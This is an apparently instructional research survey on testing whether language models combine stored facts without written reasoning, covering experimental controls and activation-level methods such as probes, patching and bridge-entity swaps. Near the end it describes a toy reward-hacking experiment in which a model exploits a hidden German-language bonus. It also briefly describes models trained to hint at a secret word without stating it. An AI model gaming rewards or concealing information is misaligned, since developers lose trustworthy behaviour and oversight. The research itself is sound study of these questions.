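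A model that passes the control can still fail the two-hop question because it doesn't retrieve the fact when needed. The control shows that the model can output "Tartu" as its answer, but the two-hop question requires it to retrieve Tartu partway through the computation and continue from there.

### Putting the facts in the prompt

The most useful control for a test of combining facts is to ask the same kind of question with the facts in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues did this in *ImplicitHop*, with reasoning off throughout. They used invented names in each chain of facts so the model couldn't answer from memory, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains with the same kinds of relations. A model that picked the end of a chain at random would be right about 6% of the time.

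On questions that required two facts, the three main models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, were always right when the prompt supplied the facts. They were right only 37% to 64% of the time from memory, although they could recall each fact when asked for it alone. Both conditions used the same no-reasoning mode and required the same number of facts. If the models couldn't answer immediately or follow a two-step question, they should have failed in the prompt condition too. The loss of 36 to 63 points must come from something specific to facts stored in the weights. The models may fail to retrieve a fact within a longer question, or they may fail to use the first fact to retrieve the second.

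The comparison doesn't distinguish between these two, and it doesn't entirely rule out a lack of depth. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can find the next one by matching names, which may take fewer layers than retrieving it from the weights. So two lookups in the prompt might fit into one pass even if two retrievals from the weights don't.

The prompt version also has to resemble the main question. In another test, Detkov and colleagues gave the same three models a list of links among 50 to 60 labelled points. The models could name a direct neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. An experimenter who used this test as the control for a question about birthplaces would wrongly conclude that the models couldn't combine two facts at all.

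Some models can't reliably combine even a few facts given in the prompt. In a later part of their series, Allen-Zhu and Li gave base models three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question that required using one of those statements. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, answered about 50% correctly, and their accuracy fell most of the way back to chance when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. If a model can't combine facts in its prompt, its failure to combine learned facts is weak evidence about its memory.

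For the Tammerand question, the experimenter can also supply one real fact at a time. If the model succeeds once the prompt says that she was born in Tartu, it can do the second step when the city is written down. If it succeeds only when the prompt supplies the country for Tartu, the problem is with the second fact. The prompt should again include decoys about other people and cities, because otherwise the model could pick the only country mentioned.

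### Why known facts may not combine

Wrong answers often suggest that the model recalled the intermediate fact. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop questions. The models recalled almost all the individual facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the questions correctly in the first wording. Their typical mistake was to name the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. If a model answers "Tartu" when asked for Tammerand's country, it has clearly recalled her birthplace despite the answer format and the lack of written reasoning, though it may simply have answered the question it was trained on.

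Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found the same mistake in 25% to 56% of the errors that models made after finetuning. Shi finetuned three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on changed facts such as a person's new citizenship, then asked two-hop questions such as who leads that person's country as head of state. The models recalled at least 97% of the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. They had correctly answered slightly more than half of such questions about the original facts, so the number of steps can't explain the whole failure.

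Shi attributes the failure to a mismatch between output and input forms, much like the one that may have kept the models from combining the facts about Russ and Hay. To test this explanation, Shi added a training signal that made activations at the end of phrases such as "the country she is a citizen of" resemble those the original model computes when it reads the country's name. The models then answered 62% to 71% of the two-hop questions correctly, although the training contained no two-hop examples.

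The method also worked on the invented people from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Llama 3 8B scored 17% with ordinary finetuning and 49% with the method. It scored 67% when the question named the bridge entity directly. So the same architecture can combine many more of these facts than a test after ordinary finetuning would suggest.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, attribute the failure to the layer in which the fact becomes available. Their finetuned models recalled at least 97% of new biomedical and academic facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that chained two of them. When Dai and colleagues copied the model's own activations for the first entity from one layer to another, accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. They used the most effective layers, so this increase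 is an upper limit on what moving the information could achieve. But the copied activations came from the same question, so the model already had useful information that it had failed to use.

They also trained models to bring this information into the middle layers, which nearly doubled one Qwen model's score. Shi tried their method on changed facts and found it did no better than ordinary finetuning. So it isn't settled whether the layer or the form of the representation matters more, and the answer may depend on the kind of fact.

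Practice in combining facts also matters, particularly for the second fact. In the experiment by Karmim and colleagues on invented people and their friends, practice helped only with people who had themselves appeared in two-hop statements. None of the nine mixtures of practice text raised accuracy above 2% for anyone else, even when the models knew 97% of the single facts about them. For the people who had appeared, practice helped only if at least some of the statements left out the friend's name, as the test questions did.

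In that experiment, the friends of unpractised people were also unpractised, so it can't show whether the person or the friend needed the practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training a small transformer on 40,000 facts about made-up symbols. The training included two-hop examples built from 95% of the facts. The model eventually learned to use the other 5% as the first step of a new two-hop question, but never as the second.

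Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to how the model answers questions about single facts. Its lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers only have to turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity instead, and the upper layers have to look up a second fact from it, which they have never had to do for an unpractised fact. They then trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, using internal activations as input. The model improved substantially on the questions it had failed, again without seeing any two-hop examples of them.

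An ability to combine facts can also disappear during training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built a small looped transformer that could answer two-hop questions about unpractised entities. When they trained it to predict every token, as language models normally do, its accuracy on these questions peaked at 78% on average and ended at 49%. It still recalled every individual fact and usually found the bridge entity, so the loss was in the second step. The experiment used a toy language with one sentence template, but the result is a good reason to test several checkpoints, since the last one may lack an ability the model had earlier.

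### Too many steps, or an unfamiliar mode

A model can fail on longer chains even when it can read every fact. When Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, Kimi answered 99% of the three-fact questions, 81% with four facts, 58% with five and 29% with six. A failure on six facts from memory would therefore be hard to attribute to memory alone. The experimenter can shorten the chain until the model succeeds, or compare the model's performance on equally long chains of well-known facts.

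Adding filler tokens or repeating the question is a weaker check. If accuracy rises, as it did in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the model probably failed partly because it had too little computation. If accuracy doesn't change, the question may still need too many steps for the model to answer it without written reasoning.

The instruction not to reason can also lower accuracy. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied five models whose reasoning mode they could switch off completely. A strict demand for only the answer lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points on average, while accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable. Without that demand, the models often reasoned in their visible replies. The demand removed some of this reasoning, so the 15-point drop doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity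 alone.

Easy questions from outside the experiment, such as the capital of France, show whether the model can answer at all with reasoning mode off. Harder single facts are less suitable because Gekhman and colleagues and Ma and Hewitt found that written reasoning helps models recall those too. If the model does worse even on easy questions, the experimenter can turn reasoning mode back on and supply only the one-line dummy, "Let me think." If its answers improve, turning the mode off probably caused the problem. More worked examples, or some finetuning on unrelated questions with immediate answers, may then make the model familiar enough with answering this way for a fair test.

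### An ordered diagnosis

The order of the controls matters because a failure in an early one makes the later ones hard to interpret.

1. Check that the model answers the main question well with written reasoning. If it doesn't, the problem isn't specific to internal use.
2. Have it complete a training sentence about each invented fact. If it can't, improve the finetuning before testing anything else.
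3. Ask easy, unrelated questions in the no-reasoning condition. If the model fails them, change the mode or the prompt.
4. Ask for each single fact in the exact format of the main question. If the model fails here but passed step 2, try an ending that matches the training sentences, or add practice with unrelated facts. From here on, count only questions for which it passes on both facts.
5. Put equivalent facts with invented names in the prompt, among decoys. If the model fails, try a shorter chain, filler and simpler wording. Until it passes, its failure from memory is uninformative.
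6. Supply one of the two real facts at a time, and read the wrong answers to see how often they name the bridge entity. This helps to locate the step that fails.
7. Ask questions of the same form and length about facts from the model's original training, filtered for shortcuts. If it succeeds on these, the finetuning is a more likely cause than the number of steps. If it fails on these too, depth remains a possible explanation.
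8. Repeat the main question on earlier checkpoints and, if possible, after a different kind of finetuning.

If the model passes steps 1 to 5 and still fails the main question, the experimenter can report that it didn't combine these facts without writing them down, after this training and in this format. The broader claim that it can't use such facts without writing them down also requires the failure to persist through the changes in steps 7 and 8.

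## Checking inside the network that the fact was retrieved and used

An experimenter often can't tell from text alone whether a model that immediately answers "Estonia" first recalled Maarja Tammerand's birthplace, Tartu. If the model answers incorrectly, the experimenter often can't tell whether it recalled Tartu but failed to use it. An experimenter who can read the model's activations can look for a representation of Tartu, and one who can also change the activations can test whether the answer depends on that representation.

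### Three ways to read an activation

The simplest method treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the end. In the last step of a forward pass, the model turns its final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The same calculation works on any earlier layer:

logits = W_U · norm(h)

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer and token position, norm rescales it as the model does just before its output, and W_U is a learned matrix with one row per token. If "Tartu" gets one of the highest logits at the end of "Maarja Tammerand's birthplace", the model has probably recalled the city by that layer. Researchers call this method vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. It needs no extra training, but it can miss information that the middle layers hold in a different form from the output. It also scores only single tokens, so when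 a name spans several, experimenters usually check just the first, which other names may share.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a model's activations. For example, experimenters could finetune the model on the birthplaces of a few hundred invented people, record the activation at the end of each name, and train a probe to predict the city from it. Because a probe learns whatever format the model uses, it can find information that the projection misses.

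Experimenters can also have a language model describe the activation. In Patchscopes, they write a second prompt that lists a few names with descriptions and ends with a placeholder, then put the activation in the placeholder's position. If the model continues with "Tartu is a city in Estonia", the activation probably encoded Tartu. An activation oracle is a model finetuned to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.

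### Bridge entities in Llama 2 and Llama 3

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used vocabulary projection to look for bridge entities in three Llama 2 models. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They measured the log-probability that the projection gives to the first token of his name at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", then replaced the song with "Thriller", which he didn't sing, and measured again.

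In the largest model (70 billion parameters), the right song gave the higher score 78% of the time at the best layer, against 50% by chance. A song title might make the model recall its singer regardless of the relation in the prompt, so Yang and colleagues also kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The right relation gave the higher score 76% of the time. For the smallest model, the two figures were 71% and 63%.

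These percentages include any increase, however small. A rise in Wonder's probability from one in a million to two in a million would count as a success, so the model didn't necessarily recall him in 78% of cases.

For the second step, Yang and colleagues changed the activation slightly in the direction that raises Wonder's score, and checked whether the model's answer moved towards its answer to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, the answer moved that way 61% to 65% of the time, and larger models did no better. The evidence was much stronger for some types of question. When a prompt identified a country by its anthem and asked for the president, both steps succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three models.

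Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes on six models to compare questions that a model got right with questions that it got wrong despite knowing both facts. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity was readable in 46% of the successes and 46% of the failures. However, it first appeared at layer 8.9 of 32 on average when the model succeeded, and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The bridge entity appeared later in the failures in four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two.

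The final answer usually became readable in higher layers, at the end of the question. Biran and colleagues concluded that the models look up the bridge entity in early layers and the answer in later ones, and can fail when the first lookup finishes too late.

To test this, they copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the forward pass continue from there. This back-patching lets the model process the later activation with its earlier layers. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

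Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, and only someone who already knows the answer can tell which pair worked. The 66% correction rate is therefore an upper limit on what better timing could achieve, and some of the corrections may be luck. Copying activations from unrelated questions between the same pairs of layers would show how many corrections happen by chance.

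Both studies are now mainly of historical interest as measures of ability, since the models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* combine facts far better than Llama 2 did. The account in which bridge entities appear early and answers appear late has also needed revision. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On two-step questions, Llama 3 8B behaved as expected, with the bridge entity becoming readable at the end of the first name at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the end of the question at layer 10.1. But on four-step questions, the answer was readable at layer 4.2, before even the first bridge entity, at layer 5.6.

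Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of a long question can bring up a likely answer before the model has worked through the chain, and that this early guess influences the final choice. Readings from shallow layers are noisy, but the reversal remained after they tried to filter out the noise. An early answer therefore doesn't prove that a model skipped the intermediate steps, because it may guess early while still working through a slower chain of lookups.

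### Why a readable fact may not be a used one

Reading "Tartu" from an activation, even very accurately, doesn't prove that the model used it, because the tool doing the reading may have supplied the city. For example, suppose a probe's training data include Tammerand with the label "Tartu". The activation certainly contains her name, so the probe can learn to associate that name with Tartu even if the model hasn't learned her birthplace.

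Models that describe activations have a similar problem. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested a trained describer on questions that earlier work had used to evaluate such methods. The describer averaged 64%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored the same when given only the original text and the question. The describer could therefore have reached its score by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge.

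Li and colleagues then taught a model invented facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. Neither the trained describer nor Patchscopes could read any of these facts from the model's activations. When they instead taught the facts only to the describing model, it named the right attributes 12% to 50% of the time, although the activations came from a model that had never learned them. Guessing explains part of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets one attempt per layer. Still, an experimenter who saw only these descriptions might credit the model under study with knowledge it didn't have.

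Alternatively, the model may reach the answer before the bridge entity. A model that goes straight from "Tammerand" to "Estonia" may then activate associations with Estonia, including Tartu. The reading would be correct, but Tartu would have played no part in producing the answer.

Finally, the model may retrieve the fact but not use it. For example, the small transformer trained by Zhang and colleagues found the bridge entity but couldn't use it to look up the second fact. Training can also make a bridge entity readable without rewarding the model for using it, as the extra training signal did in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

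Information can also be readable well before it has any effect. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, which continent various countries are in. For each pair of questions about two countries, they found a direction in the activations that distinguished the countries, after removing the part that encoded the continent. The direction was readable in early layers, but reversing it there had no detectable effect on the answer. Reversing it in later layers changed both the answer and the continent that the model went on to represent. A probe on an early layer would therefore find the country without showing when, or whether, the model used it.

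### Controls for a reading

The most important control for a probe is to test it on people who weren't in its training data. The people used to train the probe and the people used to test it must all be in the model's finetuning data. If the probe predicts "Tartu" for Tammerand without having been trained on her, it can't have memorised her label. When Li and colleagues trained a probe on 160 invented people and tested it on 40 others, its accuracy was between 18% and 38%, depending on the attribute. This is weak evidence for some of the attributes, because each had at most ten possible values and the test included only 40 people.

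It isn't always obvious what to hold out when testing a probe. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Probes could identify the secret word almost perfectly, even when the models were answering unrelated requests. But the probes' training and test data came from the same finetuned copies, so the probes may have learned to recognise each copy rather than its word. A stricter test would train the probes on some copies and test them on others. Bersia and Gaintseva point out that the probes' accuracy doesn't show that a model was using the word on unrelated requests.

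Experimenters should also repeat the reading on the model before finetuning, training a new probe on its activations. If the new probe can predict "Tartu" for people the model knows nothing about, it is probably inferring the city from their names. Experimenters can prevent this by assigning birthplaces to names at random when they write the finetuning documents. For vocabulary projection, Bersia and Gaintseva subtracted the original model's average activation from the finetuned model's and projected the difference. The subtraction removes what the two models share and leaves what the finetuning added.

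Shuffling the labels provides the chance level. The experimenter reassigns the cities among the people at random, trains the probe again, and tests it on held-out people with their true cities. Several shuffles are better than one, because a probe trained on a single shuffle can score well by luck. For a method without training, such as vocabulary projection, comparing the score for each person's own city with the scores for other people's cities is enough. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the secret word stood out clearly from such a baseline when the model was giving hints, but hardly stood out in some of the conditions with unrelated requests.

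Timing can help rule out the possibility that the answer activated the bridge entity. If Tartu becomes readable at layer 10 and Estonia at layer 18, Estonia is unlikely to have activated Tartu. The opposite order is harder to interpret, because "Estonia" is a more common word than "Tartu" and a readout method may detect it at an earlier layer even if the model retrieved Tartu first. Timing is even weaker evidence for chains longer than two steps, because of the reversal that Liu and colleagues found.

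Failing to read a fact from a model's activations is poor evidence that the model lacks it. Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle trained on the original model recovered the secret word 94% of the time from copies finetuned only to give hints about it. An oracle trained on activations from a copy with the same secret word recovered it only 35% of the time. The word was still readable inside this second oracle, which had apparently learned not to report it. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested whether three small models' activations contained the names of objects after the models read descriptions of them. Patchscopes stayed near chance, but inserting the activations into another prompt made the right name more probable. Experimenters should therefore try more than one method before concluding that a fact is absent.

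### Patching one run into another

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the answer, using two prompts that differ in the fact of interest. Suppose the model has also learned that another invented composer, Ilze Ozolmane, was born in Riga. The clean prompt is "Maarja Tammerand's birthplace is in the country of", and the corrupted prompt has Ozolmane's name instead. In the patched run, the experimenter gives the model the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the clean run. The two names should have the same number of tokens so that the positions match.

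The usual measure is the logit of "Estonia" minus the logit of "Latvia", read before the model has written anything. Suppose the difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The recovery ratio is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75.

A ratio of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a ratio of 1 means it fully restored the clean difference. Here the patch closed three quarters of the gap. The model favours Estonia over Latvia by odds of about 55 to 1 in the clean run, Latvia over Estonia by about 7 to 1 in the corrupted run, and Estonia over Latvia by about 12 to 1 in the patched run.

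The ratio shouldn't be read as an accuracy, because in this example the model starts to prefer Estonia as soon as the ratio passes one third. The ratio can also be negative or greater than 1, and it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. Experimenters should therefore report the three logit differences as well, and choose pairs for which the model clearly prefers a different answer in each run.

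The reverse experiment puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much the preference for Estonia falls. This tests whether the model needs the original activation, while patching the clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. The results can differ if the network has more than one way to find the country.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) treats a restored answer as evidence that the patched activation carries information the model needs, but a restored answer doesn't show which information that is. At the first layer, the activation for "Tammerand" contains little more than her name, and patching it in would give a ratio close to 1 even if the model went straight from her name to Estonia. Patching the last token can also mislead, because the new state may only help the model retrieve the answer, as in the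 experiment by Jang and colleagues.

An experimenter needs to find where in the network the effect occurs, which can take a lot of computation. A prompt of 12 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 384 combinations of layer and position, and each requires its own forward pass. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a method that takes less computation, called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once so that exact patching is needed only for the most promising combinations. Patching can establish that changing the activation changed the output, and in that sense it permits "definitive causal claims", as the book puts it, but establishing that the activation stood for Tartu requires a more specific test.

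### Swapping the bridge entity

In the decisive test, researchers predict how the answer will change, then replace the bridge entity inside the network. If the model goes from Tammerand to Tartu to Estonia, replacing Tartu with Riga should make it answer "Latvia". Damage to the network could easily stop the model from giving the right answer, but would seldom make it answer "Latvia".

It is hard to swap the city without changing anything else. An activation from Ozolmane's prompt contains Riga, but it may also contain her name and a direct association with Latvia. One remedy is to average the activations for many people born in Riga, so that their individual names largely cancel out. The experimenter does the same for people born in Tartu, leaving out Tammerand, then subtracts the Tartu average from the Riga average and adds the result to Tammerand's activation.

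The average could still carry "Latvia" rather than "Riga", so the experimenter should ask a second question about the city, such as which river runs through it. It also helps to put the question after the point of the swap, as in "Maarja Tammerand's birthplace is in the country of". At the word "birthplace", the model hasn't yet read whether it will need the country or the river. If the activation there represents the city, the same swap should change both answers:

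| Cities of the people who supply the new activation | Country | River |
|---|---|---|
| Tartu | Estonia | Emajõgi |
| Narva | Estonia | Narva |
| Riga | Latvia | Daugava |

The Narva row is especially useful because the river should change while the country stays the same, and a direct association with a country can't produce that pattern. The model must know the rivers, so the experimenter should first ask about them with the city's name in the prompt.

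The first row is a control in which the answers should stay the same. Zhang and colleagues ran this control on their small transformer by replacing the state for a bridge entity with a state for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, the model often lost the right answer after the replacement, because its representation of an entity still depended on which fact had led to it. As training went on, the replacement preserved the right answer more often, and the model also got better at new two-hop questions. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the model was using it. Zhang and colleagues also made sure that the token after the patch couldn't already contain the final answer.

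The test also works on longer chains. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) applies it to a looped model that had to follow ten stored facts in sequence. Replacing the current entity with a different one changed the next entities in the chain, though how far the effect reached depended on where in the computation the swap occurred. When the replacement represented the same entity but came from a different fact, the model kept its original answer in more than 98% of cases, and in more than 99% when the experimenters replaced only the part of the activation that encoded the entity.

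*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) adds two useful controls, although its facts are in the prompt and the model writes out its steps. A swap counts as successful only if the model gives the exact answer that the new entity implies. One control puts the same activations in a random position, where they shouldn't produce that answer. The other inserts an entity that doesn't appear in any of the available facts, so no particular answer follows from it. For Tammerand, the equivalent would be a city the model has never encountered.

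Another useful comparison is a random change of the same size, since any large enough change may disturb the answer. Wei and colleagues generated eight random changes for each real one. They also fitted their measure of continent on six countries with one wording and tested it on other countries with two other wordings. Without separate test cases, an experimenter could pick the layer where a swap happens to work and then report the same cases as confirmation.

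### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known swap in a commercial model. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had first identified the state as Texas or had memorised the answer.

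They built a second model that approximates parts of the first with about 30 million features, units that often stand for a recognisable concept. Then they traced which features contributed to which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for the word "capital", promoted "Austin". There was also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that didn't pass through Texas.

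Because the tracing describes only the approximate model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features mostly unchanged. To find the California features, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

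That answer is strong evidence that the model can use its internal representation of a state to find the capital, since nothing in the prompt mentions California or Sacramento. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came from each path. The experimenters chose how strongly to activate California, and a strong enough signal could override a shortcut that normally contributes a lot. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes took a stronger signal. To estimate how much the two-step path contributes, an experimenter could remove only the Texas features and measure how much of Austin's lead over other capitals remains.

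A shortcut is unsurprising here because many documents mention Dallas and Austin together. Using an invented person with a real birthplace instead would avoid this problem.

Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies, including the Dallas example, from these successes. The Dallas result shows that two-step reasoning occurs inside a forward pass, but not how common it is.

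### Why a failed ablation does not rule out use

An ablation removes or overwrites part of the network's computation. Suppose an experimenter overwrites Tammerand's activation at layer 12 with an average over many people, and the model still answers "Estonia". The model may have used her birthplace anyway, because the fact could have reached the answer from an earlier layer, or later layers could have retrieved it again.

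Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how often a second route exists. They tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 2,000 single-fact prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer after which the model could answer "German" without processing Merkel's name any further. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

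They then searched for a minimal set of layers, or route, that could retrieve the fact. They gave every skipped layer activations from the same prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. No single layer held the fact. The average route had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, and many routes skipped layers in between.

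When Hochman and colleagues extended the search into deeper layers, they found a different route to the same fact in 80% of cases for Llama and 83% for Qwen. The alternative routes were longer and ended much later, at layer 13.9 and layer 18.1 on average. For about a third of the prompts, the model could combine the beginning of one route with the end of the other. An ablation that blocks one route may therefore leave another that still works.

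It isn't clear how often the model uses the deeper routes when nobody intervenes, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that these routes may be unused leftovers from training. There are probably more routes than they found, because their search couldn't detect every one. They studied single facts, and bridge entities in two-hop questions may have more or fewer routes. Still, an ablation can fail because another route takes over, even if the model doesn't normally use that route.

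A broader ablation is more informative. When Hochman and colleagues let the first route finish and then overwrote Merkel's activations in all later layers with the other person's, both models stopped giving the right answer in more than 99% of cases. For Tammerand, the experimenter would overwrite the bridge entity at every layer and position where it is readable. A broad ablation can also damage the model's other abilities, so the experimenter should check that the model still answers questions about the same person that don't involve her birthplace.

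Redundancy can also make a swap fail. In another test, Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers the finished representation of the right person and gave all earlier layers another person's activations. Llama failed to give the right answer in 45% of cases and Qwen in 56%, because later tokens had also drawn on the earlier layers. If swapping in "Riga" at one layer doesn't produce "Latvia", the experimenter should try swapping it in at several layers together before concluding that the model doesn't use the city.

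### Which checks need access to the weights

| Check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers, with or without written reasoning | Text only |
| Logit difference between "Estonia" and "Latvia" without patching | Token probabilities |
| Teaching the model an invented fact | Finetuning, which some providers offer for closed models |
| Vocabulary projection | Activations and the output matrix |
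| Probes and trained describers | Activations, and training of the reader |
| Patchscopes, activation patching, swaps and ablations | The ability to change activations during a run |
| Comparison with the model before finetuning | The same access to both versions |

Outside researchers can read or change activations only in models with downloadable weights, or through services that run such models and expose their activations. For closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, only the developer and anyone it gives access can run these checks. Outsiders can finetune some closed models on invented facts and measure their answers, as Balesni and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but they can't check whether the bridge entity was involved.

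Results from an open model don't necessarily apply to a closed one, or even to another open one. Wei and colleagues compared three model families in a version of their experiment with two countries in each question. By their criteria, Llama had no sustained range of layers in which changing the request affected the answer. Gemma had one, but it partly overlapped with the layers in which the answer formed. To claim that a particular model used Tammerand's birthplace internally, an experimenter therefore needs to do a swap in that model. Without one, the experimenter can report only that the model acted on the fact before writing anything.

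## Testing whether a learned fact changes behaviour

In most of the tests so far, the model has to give an answer that follows from a fact, such as "Estonia". For safety, it often matters more whether a fact changes what a model does. For example, a model that has learned how its developer grades code might start writing code to get high grades. Actions are harder to score than answers because several may be reasonable, so experimenters have to compare how often a trained model and a control model take the action that makes sense given the fact. Finetuning can also change a model's behaviour without the model looking up the fact.

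### Seven fictional chatbots

The usual design comes from Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*. They tested whether a model could do a task if its training had described the task but given no examples. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They finetuned the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of the chatbots. Each test prompt then named a chatbot and gave an input, and the model had to respond as that chatbot without written reasoning.

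The model failed when its training data repeated a single description of each chatbot 300 times. Accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. They then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots at work helped only when the descriptions were also reworded.

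Even the smallest models learned to recall a chatbot's description in response to a new kind of prompt, but they were much worse at acting on it. Some of those failures occurred because the model couldn't do the task described. For example, a model might recall that Aardvark gives calling codes but be unable to produce the code for Zimbabwe. The smaller models also did worse than the larger ones when the prompt contained the description, so a low score partly reflects how well a model can do the task, as well as how well it uses learned facts.

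In a two-step version, the prompt referred to "Latent's AI assistant", and separate training documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%. With one prompt, though, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. Berglund and colleagues think only out-of-context reasoning can explain this. That conclusion holds only if the models seldom used German when the prompt referred to the other six chatbots, because training on hundreds of sentences about German could make a model more likely to write German in general.

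### A hidden reward for German

Berglund and colleagues also built a toy case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. They finetuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, then trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The prompt, in English, asked for a film review, and the reward was

reward = positive sentiment (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German.

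A control model had the same training except that the experimenters removed every description of Pangolin. It learned to write increasingly positive reviews and levelled off at a reward of about 0.95, without discovering the bonus for German. The model that had seen the descriptions wrote 88% of its reviews in German after 500 training steps and earned an average reward of 9.16. About 8.8 of that came from the German bonus, so the model had lost much of the reward for sentiment.

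These averages cover 50 runs per model, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the 88% doesn't measure how often the model used what it had learned about Pangolin. A few early German reviews would have been enough to produce that rate, because reinforcement learning would then have made them more common. The important result is that only one of the two models tried German.

Removing the descriptions of Pangolin probably also removed most mentions of German from the control model's finetuning data. The first model may therefore have written in German because it associated Pangolin with German, or because it had become more likely to write German in any context. A better control would be a model finetuned on text stating that Pangolin answers in French and another chatbot answers in German.

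### Facts that no document states

In 2024, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues showed that a model can also act on a fact it has to infer from many training examples. They finetuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between "City 50337" and various known cities. No document identified the city, but together the distances implied that it was Paris. Without writing out any reasoning, the model could then name the city and answer questions about it, such as what people commonly eat there.

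In another task, the training data consisted of inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2. The model could often write the function's definition, invert it and combine it with other functions. It did worse when the same examples were in the prompt instead of the training data. But the results were unreliable, and the model never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them.

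This design prevents a model from succeeding by repeating a sentence it was trained on. It also shows that stating a fact and using it are partly separate abilities. A follow-up check on the functions found a correlation of only about 0.16 between how accurately a model computed a function on unfamiliar inputs and how well it could define that function. A model that can't state what it learned may still act on it, so an experiment should test both abilities.

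### A nearly constant shift

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for many of these results, arguing that finetuning often adds nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the text is about. A model finetuned to be cautious, for example, may become more cautious everywhere, without retrieving any fact when it gets a question. It would pass a no-reasoning test because it doesn't need to write a fact down.

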